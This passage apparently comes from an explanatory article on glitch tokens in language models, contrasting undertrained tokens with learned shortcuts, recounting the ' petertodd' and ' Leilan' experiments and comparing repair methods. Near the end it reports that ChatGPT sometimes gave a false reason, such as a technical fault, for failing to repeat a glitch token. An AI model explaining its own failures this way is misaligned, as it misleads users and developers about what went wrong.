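A token's training signal depends on how often it occurs and how varied its contexts are. " SolidGoldMagikarp" occurred too rarely in GPT-J's training data, while "CHANTABILITY" probably occurred many times in one setting. The Chinese advertising tokens seem to have occurred rarely and in few contexts. As with bugs and features in image models, there is no obvious gap between the two kinds of case. Land and Bartolo's 1% limit is a practical cutoff on this kind of scale.

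The two explanations are easiest to tell apart when a token is either absent from the training data or common in it. The model can't have learned a misleading pattern from a token that never appeared in training. If a token appears often and in varied contexts but still causes errors, a shortage of examples is an unlikely cause, and a misleading pattern is worth looking for.

For failures between these ends, adding more training data can support either explanation, depending on which text developers add. Suppose a model has learned to associate a lottery phrase with spam but can't translate it, because it lacks examples of the phrase used in other ways. More spam pages would strengthen the association, as expected of a non-robust feature. News articles that use the phrase in full sentences would probably teach the model what it means, as expected if the cause were a missing training signal.

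Reporting how often such a token occurs, how varied its contexts are and which task the model failed is more informative than choosing between the two labels. For the Opus 5 prompt, this would help only if someone first showed that a particular token was responsible.

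## What goes wrong when the two are confused?

Someone who mistakes an undertrained token for a learned pattern may look for meaning in output that has none, or choose a repair that can't work. The opposite mistake is to blame the tokenizer for a pattern the model learned.

### Reading meaning into " petertodd"

" petertodd" is token 37,444 in the vocabulary that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J share. The string probably comes from a Bitcoin developer's username, but the replies described here are not information about him.

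In 2023 Watkins reported that GPT-3 responded to this token differently from any other. While asking davinci-instruct-beta to repeat glitch tokens, he added "immediately!" to the request on a whim. With this token, the model spelled out "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!" letter by letter. Adding the word produced nothing noteworthy with other glitch tokens.

GPT-3's poems about " petertodd" were mostly bleak, and it associated the token with words such as "tyrant" and "antagonist". Watkins also asked which character in various well-known stories was most closely related to the token. The table shows the most common answers from davinci-instruct-beta, with counts out of 250, and from text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback.

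| Setting | davinci-instruct-beta | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| The Bible | Satan (75) | Melchizedek |
| Harry Potter | Voldemort (89) | Severus Snape |
| The Simpsons | Mr Burns (47) | Comic Book Guy |
| Star Wars | Darth Sidious (93) | C-3PO |

Watkins presented these results as unexplained. He thought machine learning theory might explain why the token caused erratic behaviour, but not why it caused this particular kind.

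One reader predicted that every language model will have glitch tokens, because they correspond to "antimemes", ideas that people avoid thinking about. With a different tokenizer, the reader argued, another string would replace " petertodd" but produce very similar output, because a model needs the underlying concept to imitate human language.

The first half of this prediction is nearly right, since Land and Bartolo confirmed undertrained tokens in every model they tested. But the counts don't fit the proposed reason. Jamba has only six confirmed cases, including "ronicsystems", and GPT-NeoX 20B has only ten. OLMo v1.7, which uses the same tokenizer as GPT-NeoX but was trained on different text, has many more. A list of ideas that people avoid should not change that much between large collections of text. The survey doesn't fully refute the claim, because Land and Bartolo looked for tokens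 that a model can hardly produce, not at what the model associates with them.

The second half of the prediction fits the evidence less well. Fell, who has searched several of OpenAI's models for glitch tokens, reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 treat " ForCanBeConverted", a glitch token in their newer vocabulary, as different ordinary words depending on the context. Asked for a story, they write a formulaic one around a word such as "impossible" or "innovate", with no villain. Fell suspects that training on human feedback made the stories blander, so this is not a perfect comparison with GPT-3. But the associations also seem to change between models that share a vocabulary. A participant in the discussion of Watkins's findings reported that GPT-J did not seem to share GPT-3's associations with " petertodd".

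### What a few real examples can teach

GPT-3 may also have learned something about " petertodd" from its training text. According to Fell, GPT-2 identifies the name fairly well as belonging to "a crypto guy". After OpenAI changed ChatGPT in February 2023, the string probably reached the model as three tokens, and ChatGPT wrote verses praising the Bitcoin developer. Its training data must therefore have included text about him. GPT-3's may have included some of that text too, perhaps with the username as a single token.

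Another reader suggested that the token often appears near cryptographic hashes, which are long strings of random-looking characters. A model could learn from such pages that unpredictable text tends to follow the token. This might help explain the replies about entropy and chaos that Watkins collected, though nobody has tested the idea.

The token " Leilan" shows more clearly how a few contexts might combine. Leilan is a character in the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons, a winged fighter associated with fire. Tell Leilan is also an archaeological site in Syria, so the name should appear in texts about ancient Mesopotamia and its goddesses. Watkins had three GPT-3 models complete "Leilan is the archetype of" and counted the themes in the completions. He ran the prompt 500 times on at least the second and third models.

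| Model | Goddess | Motherhood | Mesopotamia |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (the base model) | 43% | 32% | 6% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 67% | 58% | 1% |
| text-davinci-003 | 93% | 66% | 87% |

Watkins points out that no traditional mythology has a goddess called Leilan. The models seem to have merged the game character with the archaeology, as one would expect after training on a few examples of each. This explanation is weaker than it looks, because Watkins searched for sources after seeing the output, and a search for any name is likely to turn up something suitable. Still, it doesn't require a hidden concept, and it is consistent with how much the themes vary between models.

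Even a vector that belongs to no token can produce vivid and consistent answers. The forum post *nokens a potential method of investigating glitch tokens* proposed that random points in a model's embedding space would probably reproduce glitch-like behaviour. *Mapping the semantic void* reports that GPT-J's definitions of such points kept returning to a few topics, such as holes, small flat yellowish-white things and people who are not members of the British royal family. Which topics came up depended on how far the point was from the average embedding.

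*What's up with all the non-Mormons?* extended the experiment to fifteen other open models from four families, and many of the same odd definitions appeared again. This agreement doesn't support the antimeme theory, because no string of text corresponds to these points, so it can't come from anything the models learned about a particular token. It may come from the wording of the prompt and from patterns that models learn from similar training text.

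Watkins did use some controls for " petertodd". When he asked text-davinci-003 what you get if you cross " petertodd" with language, about 35% of the replies mentioned AI, compared with 6% for " gmaxwell", a glitch token with a similar origin, and 4% for the made-up name "petertogg". The reply therefore depends on the token, but it's unclear from this whether training gave the token that association or its vector ended up in an unusual place by chance. Running the same prompts with many random vectors would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers can do this with GPT-J, but not with GPT-3, because OpenAI never released its embeddings.

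### Choosing the wrong remedy

Adversarial training, which trains a model on altered inputs, is a remedy for non-robust features and does little for an undertrained token.

Suppose a company's chatbot misreads the product name "fortawesome" because the name is a single undertrained token. The engineers mistake this for a non-robust feature, so they collect reworded customer questions that make the chatbot fail and train it on those. If none of the questions contains the token, its input embedding gets no correction and the chatbot still misreads the name. If some contain it, the token gets a little training by accident, but the chatbot mainly learns that the answer should stay the same when the token appears, and may still not learn what the product is.

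Conversely, a better-matched tokenizer wouldn't stop a model from treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction, because the word is common in English text. The remedy is to change the training examples, for instance by adding many pairs in which "nobody" appears and the second sentence follows from the first.

For undertrained tokens, the best time to act is before training. Land and Bartolo recommend the following checks:

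- Process text in the same way for the tokenizer, for the model's training and for users' input, with particular care over line endings and special tokens that appear in plain text.
- Build the tokenizer from text that is representative of the model's training data.
- Check the finished tokenizer for unreachable tokens.
- Search for undertrained tokens after a small test run, before paying for the full one.

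Land and Bartolo also mention BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some merges during training so that the model sees the same word split in different ways. This should help with fragments, because "practitioner", for example, would sometimes be split into " practition" and "er", giving the model some training on the fragment. BPE-dropout can't help with a username that is missing from the training text. They know of no direct comparisons of such techniques on the most capable models.

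Developers can also remove dead entries, which waste places in a vocabulary of fixed size. Replacing them with more useful tokens would let the model process the same text in fewer tokens and with less computation. To get this benefit, developers mostly have to find the dead entries before training, because a token added afterwards would itself be untrained. They can safely remove an unreachable entry from a finished model, since no text produces it. An entry like "rastructure" is harder to remove, because the tokenizer forms it as an intermediate step in building "Infrastructure".

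Once a model is in use, developers can train it further on text that contains the token, or repair the token directly. Three published methods of repair work inside the model:

- **GlitchProber** adjusts values in the model's intermediate layers while the model is running, to correct the abnormal ones that a glitch token causes.
- **GlitchEdit** rewrites the token's embedding.
- **GlitchCleaner**, by Fan, Li and Li, adds a small trained branch to the model and leaves the original weights alone.

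GlitchCleaner's branch uses a common technique called LoRA. In outline, where a layer would normally multiply its input *x* by a large matrix *W*, a gated LoRA branch changes the result to

$$y = Wx + g\,BAx$$

*A* and *B* are thin matrices that take little compute to train. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while *A* and *B* might hold 65,536 between them. The gate *g* controls whether the addition applies. When *g* is zero, the layer works as it did before, so the repair can in principle leave normal tokens unaffected.

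Tang and colleagues compared these methods with GlitchPatch, which replaces a glitch token with other tokens before the text reaches the model. The fix rate is the share of glitch tokens that pass all the tests after repair, averaged over ten models. The last column gives accuracy on more practical tasks, such as answering questions about a named thing or completing a name in code, for 2,000 glitch tokens on each of five models.

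| Method | Mean fix rate | Range across models | Accuracy on practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | none | none | 45.2% |
| GlitchProber | 24.6% | 12.4% to 36.2% | 46.8% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4% | 50.8% to 66.4% | 51.9% |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.7% | 59.1% to 81.3% | 57.9% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.1% | 80.5% to 91.0% | 67.8% |

Tang and colleagues developed GlitchPatch, so they were testing their own tool against competing ones. They had less reason to be unfair to GlitchEdit, which several of them had also helped develop. GlitchProber's low score needs an independent check. In their GlitchProber paper, Zhang and colleagues report an average repair rate 13.27% better than a baseline's, but that gain can't be compared with these fix rates.

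A plausible explanation for the ranking is that adjusting the later layers towards normal values can't supply spelling or meaning that an embedding never encoded, while new embedding values or different tokens can. But most of the tokens compared are probably not severely undertrained, so the results don't establish which method is best for those that are.

GlitchEdit repaired more than half of the glitch tokens, as measured by the test, but raised accuracy on the practical tasks by less than seven percentage points. A developer who needs a product name to work should therefore try that name in realistic requests.

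Researchers have also linked glitch tokens to unsafe output, so choosing a remedy that works can matter for safety as well as accuracy.

### Predicting the wrong trend

Glitch tokens and non-robust features may each persist even as developers train larger models on more text, but for different reasons.

The usefulness of a non-robust feature is an average over the data, so it doesn't depend on how much data there is. In the earlier example, negation words have a usefulness of 0.35 as a sign of contradiction. A dataset a thousand times larger, written by the same kind of people in the same way, would give the same 0.35 and provide the model with more evidence that the shortcut works.

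For an undertrained token, what counts is how often it occurs. If the token makes up a fraction *q* of the training text, and the text contains *N* tokens, the expected number of occurrences is *Nq*. If the occurrences are scattered at random, the chance of seeing none at all is about

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-Nq}$$

The table applies this to three imaginary tokens.

| Share of the text | Expected in 1 trillion tokens | Expected in 10 trillion tokens | Chance of none in 10 trillion |
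|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 billion | 10 | 100 | almost zero |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 0.1 | 1 | 37% |
| none | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Adding more text of the same kind fixes the first token, may fix the second, and never fixes the third. A username from a forum that the developers always filter out is like the third token. Real occurrences also cluster on a few pages, so the chance of missing a rare token altogether is higher than the formula gives.

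Using a larger model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Land and Bartolo's results allow eight comparisons between closely related models that share a tokenizer. The larger model has fewer confirmed undertrained tokens in six of them, but never zero. The models in some pairs also differ in their training, so the six reductions may not be due to size.

A change of tokenizer has a more sudden effect. Fell notes that new glitch tokens appeared when OpenAI moved to a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and he recalls only one old glitch token, "davidjl", carrying over. Anyone who kept testing the old list would have seen nearly all the failures vanish at once. They might have concluded that the new models were much more robust, when the new tokenizer was just splitting the old strings into different tokens.

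A forecast about undertrained tokens should therefore start from the next model's tokenizer and training data, while one about a learned shortcut should start from whether the developers plan to change the mix of examples. The trend in one is little help in predicting the trend in the other.

### Blaming the tokenizer for everything

After the discoveries of 2023, some people argued that glitch tokens were an ordinary software mistake and revealed little about neural networks in general. This argument is reasonable for tokens that never appeared in a model's training data, but it is wrong to apply it to every strange reply.

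Suppose a model is asked whether "He is not awake" follows from "A man is sleeping", and it answers that the sentences contradict each other. The model has probably learned to associate negation words with contradiction. An engineer who mistakes this for a glitch token problem would look for a fault in the token " not", which is very unlikely to be undertrained because it is one of the most common tokens in English.

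The engineer could easily overlook this shortcut because it also produces correct answers. In the earlier example, a rule that looks only for negation words gets 40 of 100 contradictions and 90 of 100 other pairs right, or 65% overall. On a test set where negation words are equally common in both groups, the same rule gets 50%, no better than guessing. If the engineer attributes the one odd answer to the tokenizer, nobody is likely to run this second test, and the model will keep making the same mistake with ordinary sentences.

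One ChatGPT failure shows why the tokenizer can seem a likely cause. Users found a piece of text that made ChatGPT's replies break off suddenly. Fell thought this looked very much like the way ChatGPT stopped when it had to repeat a glitch token. The newer GPT-3.5 models also broke off, while the older text-davinci-003, which used a different tokenizer, did not. But Fell could see no known glitch token in the text. He suggested that a whole phrase might be so improbable to the model that it acted like a glitch token, but accepted that a faulty content filter was a reasonable alternative. Comparing the models can't establish the cause, because they differed in more than their tokenizers.

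Asking the model doesn't settle it either. Fell found that when ChatGPT failed to repeat a glitch token, it sometimes gave a false reason, such as a technical fault or an offensive word. He also found that after repeated use of glitch tokens in one conversation, some ordinary tokens began to fail, which gave him false positives in his search. Testing each suspect token in a fresh conversation avoids that problem.

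Tang and colleagues probably applied the term "glitch token" too broadly when they used it for the "see the below" prompt for Claude Opus 5. Repairing the embedding of any one punctuation mark would probably have left the other triggers working. If the cause was a learned expectation that more text would follow, the remedy would be to train the model on messages that end too early, paired with replies that point out what is missing.
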